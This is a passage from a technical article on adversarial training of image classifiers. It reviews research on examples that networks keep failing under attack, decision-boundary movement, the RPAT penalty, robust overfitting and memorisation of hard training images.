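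### When the picture changes but the answer does not

The opposite error, in which a perturbation changes an image's true class but the network keeps its old answer, is harder to notice. Tramèr and colleagues produced such errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, their algorithm searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the budget. They also altered 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results.

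At a budget of 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of the test images at that budget. It gave the original label to 96% of the automatic images, but it matched the labels people gave on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee held, but the original label was no longer correct for the images that people saw as a new digit.

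A count that uses only original labels therefore makes mistakes in both directions:

| What people see after the perturbation | Network keeps the original label | Network gives another label |
|---|---|---|
| The original class | Correct | Real failure |
| A different class | Counts as a success but is an error | Counts as a failure but may be correct |
| Nothing recognisable | Counts as a success without good reason | Counts as a failure, though no answer is right |

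Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks trained with larger budgets were more likely to keep the old answer. Raising the training budget to shorten the always-failed list can therefore hide errors. Their MNIST budgets are far larger than 8/255, but they cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) extends the idea to large, visible perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model kept every correct answer while an independent recogniser's accuracy fell to about 49%. A pilot study with five people was consistent with this gap.

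### Too small a network or too little data

To test whether examples fail because the network or the dataset is too small, a researcher trains a larger network on the same data, then the original network on more data, and recounts the failures among the same images each time. Changing both at once would hide which change helped. The researcher also has to track individual images, because a larger network can fix some failures and introduce others while its overall accuracy rises only slightly.

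In the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted, the exponents are 0.24 for parameters and 0.23 for images, so doubling either one shrinks its term by only about 15%. For a network with 316 million parameters and 100 million perfect training images, the parameter term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.14. Removing the parameter term would add about 5 points of robust accuracy and removing the data term about 11, so at that scale the shortage of data lowers robust accuracy more than the shortage of parameters does.

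Their training runs support the same conclusion. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than an earlier network with 267 million, using the same amount of computation but more images. However, they estimate that reaching human accuracy by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

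Scale also changes what remains on the list, since clear photographs leave it as networks improve and pictures that no longer match their labels stay. But 1,902 of the 2,629 images that Bartoldson and colleagues' best network got wrong still matched their labels.

### Do the labels have to match?

Wang and colleagues object to giving a clean image and its perturbed version the same label because they suspect that learning the two involves "essentially inconsistent" goals.

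For a single image, clean and robust accuracy are compatible. The budget allows the unperturbed image, so a network that classifies every allowed image correctly also classifies the clean one correctly. The two goals can conflict in two ways. First, the perturbation may change the image so much that its label becomes wrong. This can happen even during training, where Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks like a dog, or a mixture of the two, after the ten-step attack. Second, fitting one image may reduce the network's accuracy on others, depending on where the network can place its decision boundary.

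These observations would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous label | People reject the label, or disagree with each other, before any perturbation |
| Error without perturbation | The networks are wrong before the attack |
| Budget too large for the network | People still give the original label at 8/255, and the network succeeds when trained and tested at a smaller budget |
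| Changed picture | People accept the label before the attack but not after it |
| Too small a network or too little data | A larger network or more data brings success with the same labels and budget |
| Shared label too strict | People still give the original label, larger networks still fail, and the original network succeeds once training drops the requirement |

RobustBench's top model succeeds on many of the 4,000 images, so the shared label does not make success on those images impossible. It could still make success harder for a small network, so the last test in the table has to use the original network.

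### An order of checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The example is an invented test photograph labeled "horse" that four ResNet-18 networks all misclassify under PGD-10 at 8/255.

1. **Check the attack.** Save the perturbed images and measure the largest change with a separate program. Zhang and colleagues recommend this after a mistake of their own: in an early version of their attack, each round measured the budget from the previous round's output, and Fort found changes of up to 160/255. The horse's values change by at most 8/255, so the failure counts.
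2. **Check the label.** Show the unperturbed photograph to ten people without its label. Nine answer "horse".
3. **Check for clean errors.** Run the unperturbed photograph through the four networks and an ordinary one. All five answer "horse", so the failure depends on the perturbation.
4. **Shrink the budget.** The four networks start to succeed at budgets between 3/255 and 5/255. The image is neither hopeless nor a near miss.
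5. **Ask people about the attacked versions.** Use new people who have not seen the original, show each person only one of the four versions, and offer all ten classes. Most still answer "horse" for every version. If most had answered "dog", the search would end here, because the label would no longer fit.
6. **Scale up.** Train a larger network on the same images, then a ResNet-18 on many more images, and repeat each run with different starting parameters. The larger network fails both times and the ResNet-18 with more data succeeds both times, so the likeliest cause is too little data.

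If the horse had failed in every run of the last step, the shared label would remain a possible cause. The next experiment would drop the shared-label requirement and keep the network, data and budget the same.

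## How failed examples act on the loss and the decision boundary

Here, a failed training image is one whose perturbed version the current network misclassifies. Whatever the cause of the failure, training keeps adjusting the network's parameters to correct it, and those adjustments affect every other image. This applies only to training images, not to the always-failed test images shared by the four methods.

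### How hard a failed example pulls

An image classifier ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k$, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

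The last term is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Suppose a network with three classes gives a perturbed cat 10% for cat, 85% for dog and 5% for ship. The gradients on the three logits are −0.90, +0.85 and +0.05. Training moves against the gradient, so the next step raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit by nearly as much. The gradient on the cat logit is 4.5 times as large as the −0.20 it would have been if the network had given 80% to cat.

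An image that fails at every epoch exerts this pull until the end of training. When an image is misclassified, some other class is at least as probable as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most 50% and the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of at least 0.5. The gradient on a correctly classified image shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident.

The gradient on a logit can never exceed 1, but the loss has no upper limit. Take a batch in which 40% of the perturbed images fail with a true-class probability of 0.1, while the rest succeed with 0.8. The losses are 2.303 and 0.223, so the failed images supply

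$$\frac{0.4 \times 2.303}{0.4 \times 2.303 + 0.6 \times 0.223} \approx 87\%$$

of the total. Their share of the pull on the true-class logits is smaller, at 75%. Both shares depend on how confident the network is:

| True-class probability, failed images | True-class probability, other images | Failed images' share of loss | Failed images' share of pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 93% | 77% |
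| 0.1 | 0.8 | 87% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 61% | 54% |

A network that spreads its probability over several classes is closer to the last row, where the failed 40% of examples contribute well over 40% of the loss, but the rest still contribute a meaningful part.

Neither share measures the effect on the parameters. The gradient for each parameter is the error $p - y$ multiplied by the derivatives of the logits with respect to that parameter, averaged over the batch. Gradients from images that require opposite changes partly cancel, so a cat that looks like a dog and a dog that looks like a cat can both have a high loss but together move the parameters very little.

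### How an attack changes the gap between hard and easy examples

Lee and colleagues proved that perturbation adds more difficulty to hard examples than to easy ones in a simple model with two classes and a straight boundary. The model outputs $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, and $w$ has length 1. A hard example lies on the correct side at distance $d_1$ from the boundary, and an easy one lies at a larger distance $d_2$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ has size $\sigma(-d)\,\|x\|$ for an example at distance $d$, so it is larger close to the boundary.

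An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ moves both examples towards the boundary by $\varepsilon$. If all inputs have almost the same length, the gap between the two gradients is proportional to

$$\sigma(\varepsilon - d_1) - \sigma(\varepsilon - d_2).$$

The theorem states that this gap is wider with an attack than without one whenever $0 < \varepsilon < (d_1+d_2)/2$. A corollary adds that, within this range, the gap grows with the budget. With $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 4$, the numbers are:

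| Budget | Gradient, hard | Gradient, easy | Gap | Hard divided by easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.251 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.453 | 10.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.635 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.453 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.113 | 1.1 |

The gap peaks at a budget of 2.5, the midpoint of the two distances. It is symmetric around that point, so it stays wider than without an attack up to a budget of $d_1+d_2 = 5$, twice the limit in the theorem. Above 5, both gradients are close to their maximum and the gap is narrower than without an attack.

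The theorem does not imply that perturbation increases hard examples' share of the total gradient. In this model, perturbation makes their gradients larger but reduces their share. The difference between the two gradients grows at first, but the last column shows that their ratio falls at every step, and the formula makes it fall for any two distances. Here, the hard example supplies 94% of the combined gradient without an attack and 82% at a budget of 2.5.

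The theorem also requires the network to classify the hard example correctly before the attack, which excludes roughly a third of a typical ResNet-18's failures on test images. The algebra still works if $d_1$ is negative, meaning the example starts on the wrong side of the decision boundary, but the gap then widens only for budgets below $d_1+d_2$. If the hard example is further on the wrong side than the easy one is on the right side, this sum is negative and every attack narrows the gap.

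Lee and colleagues then measured the effect in real networks. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 at each of four budgets (0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255). After the first cut in the learning rate, they recorded the average length of the error vector $p - y$ for the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images. This vector is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits. Its average length was small and similar at every budget for the easy images, but rose considerably with the budget for the hard ones.

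Part of that rise may come from differences in how well each network had fitted its training images. A network trained without attacks soon classifies nearly all of them correctly, including the hard ones, whereas a network trained at 8/255 takes much longer. A second comparison avoids this problem by using only the network trained at 8/255. Perturbation raised that network's error more on hard images than on easy ones. Before the learning-rate cut, however, the hard images already had large errors without perturbation, and the gap between clean and perturbed errors started to grow only after the cut. This fits the theorem's condition that an attack can add much to an image's error only once the network handles the clean version reasonably well.

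### Where the boundary goes

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the logit of the true class equals the largest other logit. The margin is the first logit minus the second, so it is positive when the network classifies the input correctly and zero on the boundary. Ordinary training requires only that each image be on the correct side of the boundary, while adversarial training requires the same of every perturbed version within the budget, so the boundary must lie outside the region those versions occupy.

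Many researchers blame hard examples for the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. They think that the decision boundary has to bend around images close to other classes, and that a boundary with many bends misclassifies more new images. Wang and Liu call this the current consensus and cite several methods that therefore train harder on these images or train on them differently.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how the boundary moves during training. For an image that the network classifies correctly, let $R$ be the distance to the nearest boundary point $\hat{x}$. The speed of the boundary relative to that image is the rate at which $R$ changes:

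$$s = \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \phi(\hat{x},\theta)\cdot \theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x\, \phi(\hat{x},\theta)\|_1}$$

Here $\phi$ is the margin and $\theta'(t)$ is the change in the parameters. The numerator measures how fast the update raises the margin at the old boundary point $\hat{x}$, and the denominator measures how steeply the margin changes with the pixels. If an update raises the margin at $\hat{x}$ by 0.02, and changing every pixel by 1/255 in the most effective direction changes the margin by 0.01, the boundary moves away by about 2/255. A negative speed means the boundary moves closer.

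Xu and colleagues started with two partly trained ResNet-18 networks. One had only ordinary training and reached 85% accuracy on clean images but 0% under attack. The other had adversarial training and reached 75% on clean images and 42% under 20-step PGD. Xu and colleagues applied one step of adversarial training at 8/255 to a batch of images, then calculated how fast the decision boundary moved toward or away from each image that the network classified correctly without perturbation. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images within 8/255 of it on the first network and 29.4% on the second, even though the update was based on those same images.

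A perfect attack with a budget of 8/255 would flip any image closer than that to the boundary, so these images are failed examples, apart from the ones that the network gets wrong even without an attack. Correcting some of them made others worse. But the measurement covers one step from each network, and any method that minimises an average will make some images worse in a given step. Xu and colleagues also did not trace which images pushed the boundary towards the others, so the result shows a conflict between images but not that the hardest ones cause it.

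Their method, DyART, trains directly on the distances between images and the boundary. It adds a penalty that is highest for images on the boundary, falls with distance and is zero beyond a cut-off. On the network with ordinary training, the share of images within 4/255 of the boundary that it moved towards fell from 29.2% to 15.3%. After full training of a WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.69%, compared with 53.20% for PGD-AT, and clean accuracy was almost the same (85.55% and 85.65%). Moving the boundary away from vulnerable images therefore need not reduce clean accuracy. However, DyART favours the closest images only mildly. With the published CIFAR-10 settings, an image on the boundary counts only about 1.2 times as much as one 16/255 away, so much of the gain probably comes from optimising distances instead of the loss on attacked images.

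The boundary can also move too far from the training examples. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary along certain adversarial directions more than necessary, which lowers clean accuracy. Moving the boundary away from one class leaves less space for another. They limit this increase by adding training examples with deliberately wrong labels, and report notably better clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) treats the conflict between clean and robust accuracy as a question of how far the boundary should be from each image. Its method generates finer-grained adversarial examples that overlap less with the unperturbed images of other classes. It also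 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN while keeping robust accuracy competitive.

These findings are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because a boundary can be too far from an image in one direction and too close in another. But they weaken the idea that adversarial training only needs to push the boundary farther away everywhere.

### Failed examples change less under attack

Wang and Liu challenged the consensus in a different way. If failed examples are those that a network has not learned well enough, an attack should change the network's output more for them than for other examples. To test this, they computed the mean squared difference, over the classes, between each test image's logits before and after perturbation. They then averaged these differences separately for images that the network still classified correctly after perturbation and for images that it got wrong.

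They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and compared three conditions:

| Training images | Perturbation in the test | Which images' logits changed more |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | Random noise | Failed images, by a wide margin |
| With random noise | Random noise | Failed images, by less |
| With PGD (PGD-AT) | 20-step PGD | Correctly classified images |

The order reversed only in the adversarially trained network. Wang and Liu found similar patterns with a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a WideResNet-34-10 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the result does not depend on one dataset or architecture.

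The third condition changes both the training and the attack. Testing an ordinary network under PGD would not help, because PGD fools it on nearly every image and leaves almost no correctly classified images to compare with the failures. The PGD-AT network could have been tested with random noise, which would have shown whether the reversal comes from the training or the attack.

Wang and Liu conclude that the network learns failed examples too well during adversarial training. In their account, it becomes so insensitive to perturbations of these images that it treats the perturbations as noise. They then provide no useful signal about where the decision boundary should be, and the boundary ends up too close to the images.

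### Does low confidence explain the difference?

There is a simpler explanation. Failed images may have smaller logits and smaller margins to begin with, so that a small change is enough to flip the answer. Take two cats and look only at the logits for cat and dog:

| | Cat and dog logits before | Cat and dog logits after | Margin before | Margin after | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
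| Confident image | 6, 1 | 4, 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Doubtful image | 2, 1.5 | 1.5, 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The low-confidence image fails even though its logits changed one-sixteenth as much. Wang and Liu did not control for confidence, either by comparing images with equal confidence or by adjusting the changes for the size of the logits.

Controlling for the starting margin would have to reverse the result, at least for changes in the margin. An image that the network classifies correctly before the attack fails exactly when its margin falls by more than the starting margin. If two such images start with the same margin and only one fails, its margin must have fallen further. Failed images can therefore have a smaller average change for only three reasons: they may start with smaller margins, they may include images that were misclassified before the attack, or the measure may include changes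 that don't affect the margin, such as all ten logits falling by the same amount.

The second reason could matter a good deal. Wang and Liu's comparison includes images that the PGD-AT network misclassifies even without an attack, and these may make up around 35% of its failures under 20-step PGD. They are already on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the attack doesn't have to move them across it.

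The measurements by Lee and colleagues also suggest that the scale of the logits matters. In their network trained at 8/255, the attack changed the error more for hard images than for easy ones, which looks like the opposite result. But they measured probabilities, and softmax compresses changes in confident predictions. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 5 to 2 lowers the true class's probability from 99% to 88%, while a fall from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers it from 62% to 38%. The first fall is three times as large in logits but less than half as large in probability. The two studies used different images (hard training images and failed test images), so comparing them does not test this explanation directly. Still, a difference that may reverse between logits and probabilities is weak evidence about how well a network has learned something.

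"Learned better" is also misleading. A network that gave every image the same logits would score perfectly on this measure, because its logits would not change under attack, but it would classify only about one CIFAR-10 image in ten correctly. PGD-AT minimises the loss on the true label, and by that standard failed images are poorly learned. An image can have both a large error and a small logit change, so Wang and Liu's finding does not contradict the calculation that failed images produce the largest gradients.

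Their claim that the boundary is too close to failed images is correct, but showing this doesn't require measuring logits. If the network classifies an image correctly and an attack within 8/255 flips the answer, the boundary is less than 8/255 away. Logits are also an uncertain guide to that distance. Xu and colleagues point out that a larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger distance in pixels. The cause remains unproved. Insensitivity to perturbations might bring the boundary closer, or an ambiguous image might produce both a small margin and a small logit change. Tracking individual images through training would help to separate these explanations by showing whether the logit change shrinks before the boundary gets closer.

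### The Robust Perception penalty

Wang and Liu's remedy asks the logits to change steadily along the path from the clean image to the perturbed one. Halfway along the path, the logits should be halfway through their change. They call this goal Robust Perception and the training method RPAT. For each training image $x$, it works as follows:

1. Run PGD to find the perturbed image $x'$.
2. Make an intermediate image $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha(x' - x)$. The default $\alpha$ is 0.5, the midpoint.
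3. Compute the logits $z$ of all three images.
4. Divide the change in logits over each part of the path by the length of that part.
5. Add the mean squared difference between these two rates to the usual cross-entropy loss on $x'$.

With $\lambda$ for the penalty's weight, which Wang and Liu set to 1, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(x',y) + \lambda\,\text{MSE}\left(\frac{z(\tilde{x})-z(x)}{\alpha},\; \frac{z(x')-z(\tilde{x})}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

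Suppose the true class has a logit of 4 on the clean image and 2 on the perturbed one. If the midpoint has a logit of 3, both rates are −2 and there is no penalty. If the midpoint has a logit of 3.8, the rates are −0.4 and −3.6, and the squared difference is 10.24. The penalty discourages logits that barely change at first and then change abruptly near the edge of the budget.

Wang and Liu prove that a network meeting this goal exactly has no curvature along the path and a nearly constant slope there. They connect this to earlier work in which smoother networks had smoother boundaries and a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. The result limits how much the slope changes but not how steep it is.

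The penalty does not directly address the problem Wang and Liu diagnosed. If the logits do not change between $x$ and $x'$, both rates are zero and so is the penalty. A network that completely ignores perturbations therefore satisfies Robust Perception, even though they blame such insensitivity for the misplaced boundary. The penalty also applies to every training image, not just to failed ones. An improvement from RPAT is evidence that straighter changes in the logits help, but it provides little evidence about whether adversarial training had over-learned its failures.

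The improvements are modest. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy, without → with penalty | AutoAttack accuracy, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92% → 83.20% | 46.74% → 48.00% |
| TRADES | 79.67% → 80.02% | 47.62% → 47.47% |
| MART | 77.93% → 75.44% | 46.70% → 47.03% |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42% → 84.12% | 47.72% → 48.98% |

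PGD-AT and Consistency-AT improve in both clean accuracy and robustness. TRADES loses a little accuracy under AutoAttack, and MART loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.3 points of robustness. On CIFAR-100, PGD-AT gains 1.7 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.1 under AutoAttack. The largest combined improvement is for Consistency-AT on Tiny-ImageNet, where clean accuracy rises from 46.54% to 49.74% and AutoAttack accuracy from 17.60% to 18.84%.

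Wang and Liu also added the penalty to ReBAT, a stronger method that averages the parameters over training. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.25% to 86.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. The average of these two accuracies was the highest among the 13 methods they compared under the same data augmentation, although some of the figures for the other methods come from other papers.

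Replacing the mean squared difference with other measures, including cosine similarity, had little effect on the benefit. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the changes, so the gain is unlikely to come only from shrinking the logits. Using activations from earlier layers instead of logits also made little difference, with accuracies of 47.89% and 48.02% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.00% for logits.

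For PGD-AT, the 1.26-point gain under AutoAttack is a net gain of about 126 test images, or about 2% of those the network had been getting wrong. Wang and Liu report accuracies, but they don't report whether the failed images' logits changed more after training with the penalty, or whether the boundary moved away from those images. Those measurements would test their explanation more directly.

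## What happens when the model finally fits them

A failed training image keeps changing the network's parameters for as long as it fails. In a long enough run, the network usually fits even the hardest images. Its accuracy on perturbed training images then approaches 100%, but its accuracy on perturbed test images falls. Researchers disagree about whether fitting the hard images causes this fall.

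### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues named the fall robust overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 run, it set in shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, from 0.1 to 0.01. They found a similar rise in robust test error on other datasets:

| Dataset and budget | Robust test error, best → end | Clean test error, best → end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
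| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

"Best" is the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error. On the three smaller datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose substantially, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would not notice the problem.

A low learning rate seems to matter more than the cut itself. On SVHN, where Rice and colleagues started with a rate of 0.01, robust overfitting began before any cut. On CIFAR-10, they also tried lowering the rate gradually, but the network still overfitted, and its best checkpoint was worse than with a sudden cut. A likely reason is that large steps keep undoing the network's fit to individual unusual images, while small steps let these fits build up.

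Wider networks reached a better best checkpoint but still overfitted afterwards. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* and *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) both report no robust overfitting when the budget is small.

### Fitting random labels

Memorisation is easiest to study when the labels are random, because nothing in the images predicts them and a network can fit them only by memorising. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* used TRADES to train a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The network gave 99.55% of the perturbed training images their random labels. Its accuracy was 9.79% on clean test images, about what guessing would give, and 0.15% on test images under attack.

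PGD-AT, as noted earlier, could not fit the random labels, and neither larger networks nor other optimisers and learning rates helped. The difference seems to come from the loss. TRADES includes the loss on the unperturbed image, so the network memorises the unperturbed images first and their perturbed versions later. PGD-AT has to fit the perturbed images from the start, and these change whenever the parameters change. A theorem in the same work limits how much the gradient can differ between two sets of parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

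$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

Here $J$ is the loss on the perturbed image, $L$ is the loss on the unperturbed one, and $K$ limits how fast the gradient of $L$ changes with the input. When the two sets of parameters are nearly the same, the first term on the right is close to zero but $2\varepsilon K$ is not. The gradient for a perturbed image may therefore change abruptly after a tiny update. The theorem doesn't prove that this happens, but measurements on a newly initialised network found abrupt changes for PGD-AT and smoother ones for TRADES.

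An intervention gives better evidence. When training began with the loss on unperturbed images and gradually shifted to the loss on perturbed ones, PGD-AT fitted the random labels too. But at a perturbation budget of 32/255, neither method came close to 100% robust accuracy on the training images, even with the true labels.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* describes the effects of the usual safeguards against memorisation as not significant, but some of the reported differences are large. Random cropping and mirroring lowered TRADES's robust training accuracy on random labels from 99.55% to 86.10%, and adding weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered it to 69.62%. Most developers use these safeguards, so memorisation in practice is probably slower than the headline result suggests.

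The same work proposes that robust overfitting with true labels is also a form of memorisation. Some images lie so close to another class that a network should not be certain about their perturbed versions, but the one-hot label trains it to be certain. Late in training, the network memorises these labels anyway. As evidence, the work reports that two networks trained from different random starts ranked images similarly by difficulty, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means they put about 92% of all pairs of images in the same order. This is further evidence that difficulty depends mostly on the images, but it doesn't show that the labels are unsuitable, because rare but clearly labelled images would also be hard for both networks.

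### The hardest images come last

Liu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's training images into ten groups using their difficulty score and recorded each group's average loss during a single PGD-AT run. The loss fell fastest for the easiest group early in training and for the harder groups late in training. The error on perturbed test images rose during that late period.

The timing is suggestive, but lowering the learning rate could cause both changes separately. Liu and colleagues therefore also changed the training data. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on only 10,000 images, which were the easiest, a random selection or the hardest, with 1,000 from each class:

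- With the easiest images, robust accuracy on the test set did not fall during training.
- With random images, it fell in the usual way.
- With the hardest images, training failed, and the overfitting was more severe than with random images.

The pattern also held for other budgets and datasets. It was much weaker when they trained without an attack or with a single-step attack, where even the hardest images produced a network with some useful test accuracy. But they ranked the images separately for each kind of training, so the hardest 10,000 were not the same images each time.

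Liu and colleagues also trained on increasingly large sets, starting with the easiest images and adding harder ones. The harder images improved the results only with early stopping, so hard images can help a network that has not yet fully fitted them.

### Two theorems about hard training data

Liu and colleagues support these experiments with two theorems. The first concerns a linear classifier trained on two classes of data from several groups. In group $k$, the points of one class scatter around $r_k\eta$ and those of the other around $-r_k\eta$, where $\eta$ is a direction shared by all groups. A small $r_k$ puts the two classes close together, which makes the group hard.

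The classifier trains on points from just one group, $l$, and faces test points from all of them. With $p_k$ for the share of test points from group $k$ and $Z$ for a standard normal variable, its error under attack is

$$\mathcal{R}(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_k p_k \Pr\big[Z > r_k\, g(r_l) - \varepsilon\big].$$

The quantity $g(r_l)$ is the cosine of the angle between $\eta$ and the direction the classifier learned. It is larger when the training group is easier, because random scatter then distorts that direction less. So a classifier trained only on easy points makes fewer errors under attack than one trained only on hard points, even when the test includes both. By a corollary, this advantage grows with the budget.

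For example, if test points have $r_k = 5$, and $g$ is 0.8 after training on easy points and 0.6 after training on hard ones, the error rates without an attack are 0.003% and 0.13%. With an attack budget of 2, they rise to 2.3% and 15.9%.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: a straight boundary must separate the training points even after perturbation, and the inputs must have far more dimensions than there are training points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the theorem's condition allows only about 70 training images. The theorem also assumes that every group of points carries the same signal at a different strength, which leaves out wrong labels and unusual kinds of cat. Most importantly, the theorem compares training only on hard points with training only on easy ones. Robust overfitting occurs in networks that train on both, and the theorem does not show that adding hard points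 to easy ones does any harm.

The second theorem covers more general networks and uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the constant is high, a small perturbation can change the output a lot. Here, an example is hard if its label is partly random given the image. If similar images have different labels, a network can fit them all only by changing its output steeply between them. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any network that closely fits its perturbed training data, and this bound rises with the difficulty of the data and with the perturbation budget.

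Nobody can compute the exact constant for a large network, so they estimated upper bounds for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The values are in units of 10,000:

| Training images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Random | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 |
| Hardest | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 |

The upper bound for the hardest images is 12 times that for the easiest at a budget of 2/255 and 39 times at 8/255. The theorem predicts this pattern, but it gives a lower bound, and a network with a higher upper bound need not have a higher constant. Related measures have also misled researchers. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* found that a measure based on the norms of the layers, which is closely tied to the Lipschitz constant, could be lower for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true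 ones.

### Leaving the hardest images out

Lee and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly, by leaving images out of training. Their network could fit the 5,000 hardest training images when it trained on them, but got 0% of them right under attack when it did not. When they left out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network still had substantial robust accuracy on them. By the usual definition, the network memorised the hardest images and learned the easiest ones from others like them.

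The test probably overstates the contrast. The usual memorisation score leaves out one image at a time, but Lee and colleagues removed 5,000 at once. If the training set held a few similar images for an unusual one, many of them were probably removed with it. The hard images also included more birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs than vehicles, so removing them left the network with fewer examples of those animal classes.

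In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained only on the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images:

| Training budget | Easiest images, clean / robust accuracy | Hardest images, clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.46% / – | 77.60% / – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% / 62.00% | 45.47% / 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% / 51.51% | 32.17% / 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% / 39.56% | 19.92% / 8.68% |

Without an attack, both sets were almost equally useful. At 8/255, the hardest images produced a network with 8.68% robust accuracy, which is less than the 10% it would get by answering "cat" every time. Robust accuracy can fall below chance because an attack only has to change the few answers that would have been right. The network's clean accuracy was only 19.92%, so it had learned very little that applied to new images even without an attack. Uneven classes cannot be the whole reason, because Liu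 and colleagues saw training fail with equal numbers from each class.

In a third experiment, Lee and colleagues kept all 50,000 images but gave the 5,000 hardest random labels. They measured robustness with A³, an adaptive set of attacks similar in purpose to AutoAttack. These are the results for PGD-AT at the end of training:

| The 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
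| Correct labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Left out | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Correct labels on the hardest images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. When the 5,000 easiest images had random labels instead, robust accuracy fell steadily during training. By the end of a run, the network gets almost no robustness from the labels of its hardest images, and it does better without those images. These figures were measured after overfitting had set in, so they don't show that the hard images were useless at the best checkpoint.

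### A model with a memorisation feature

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model of two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example has three kinds of feature, with these average values:

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | $\eta y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust (many) | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |
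| Memorisation | 0 | $\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |

The budget $\varepsilon$ lies between $\beta\eta$ and $\eta$, so an attacker can reverse a feature of average size $\beta\eta$ but not one of size $\eta$. The memorisation feature is reliable on the hard training examples but unreliable on new ones.

Adversarial training gives the non-robust features no weight. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training examples, it divides the weight between the robust feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio $m$ to $n$. Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard examples lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal test examples, and that it raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy on hard ones. The result for hard test examples matches the direction of their experiment, where leaving out the hardest images raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

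However, the model assumes much of what it is supposed to explain. It contains a feature that works only in training, so learning that feature cannot help afterwards. All hard examples in the model also share this feature, whereas a network that memorises an image normally relies on details of that particular image.

The proof about normal examples also depends on a bias $b$, a constant that the classifier adds to its score. Accuracy on normal test examples is

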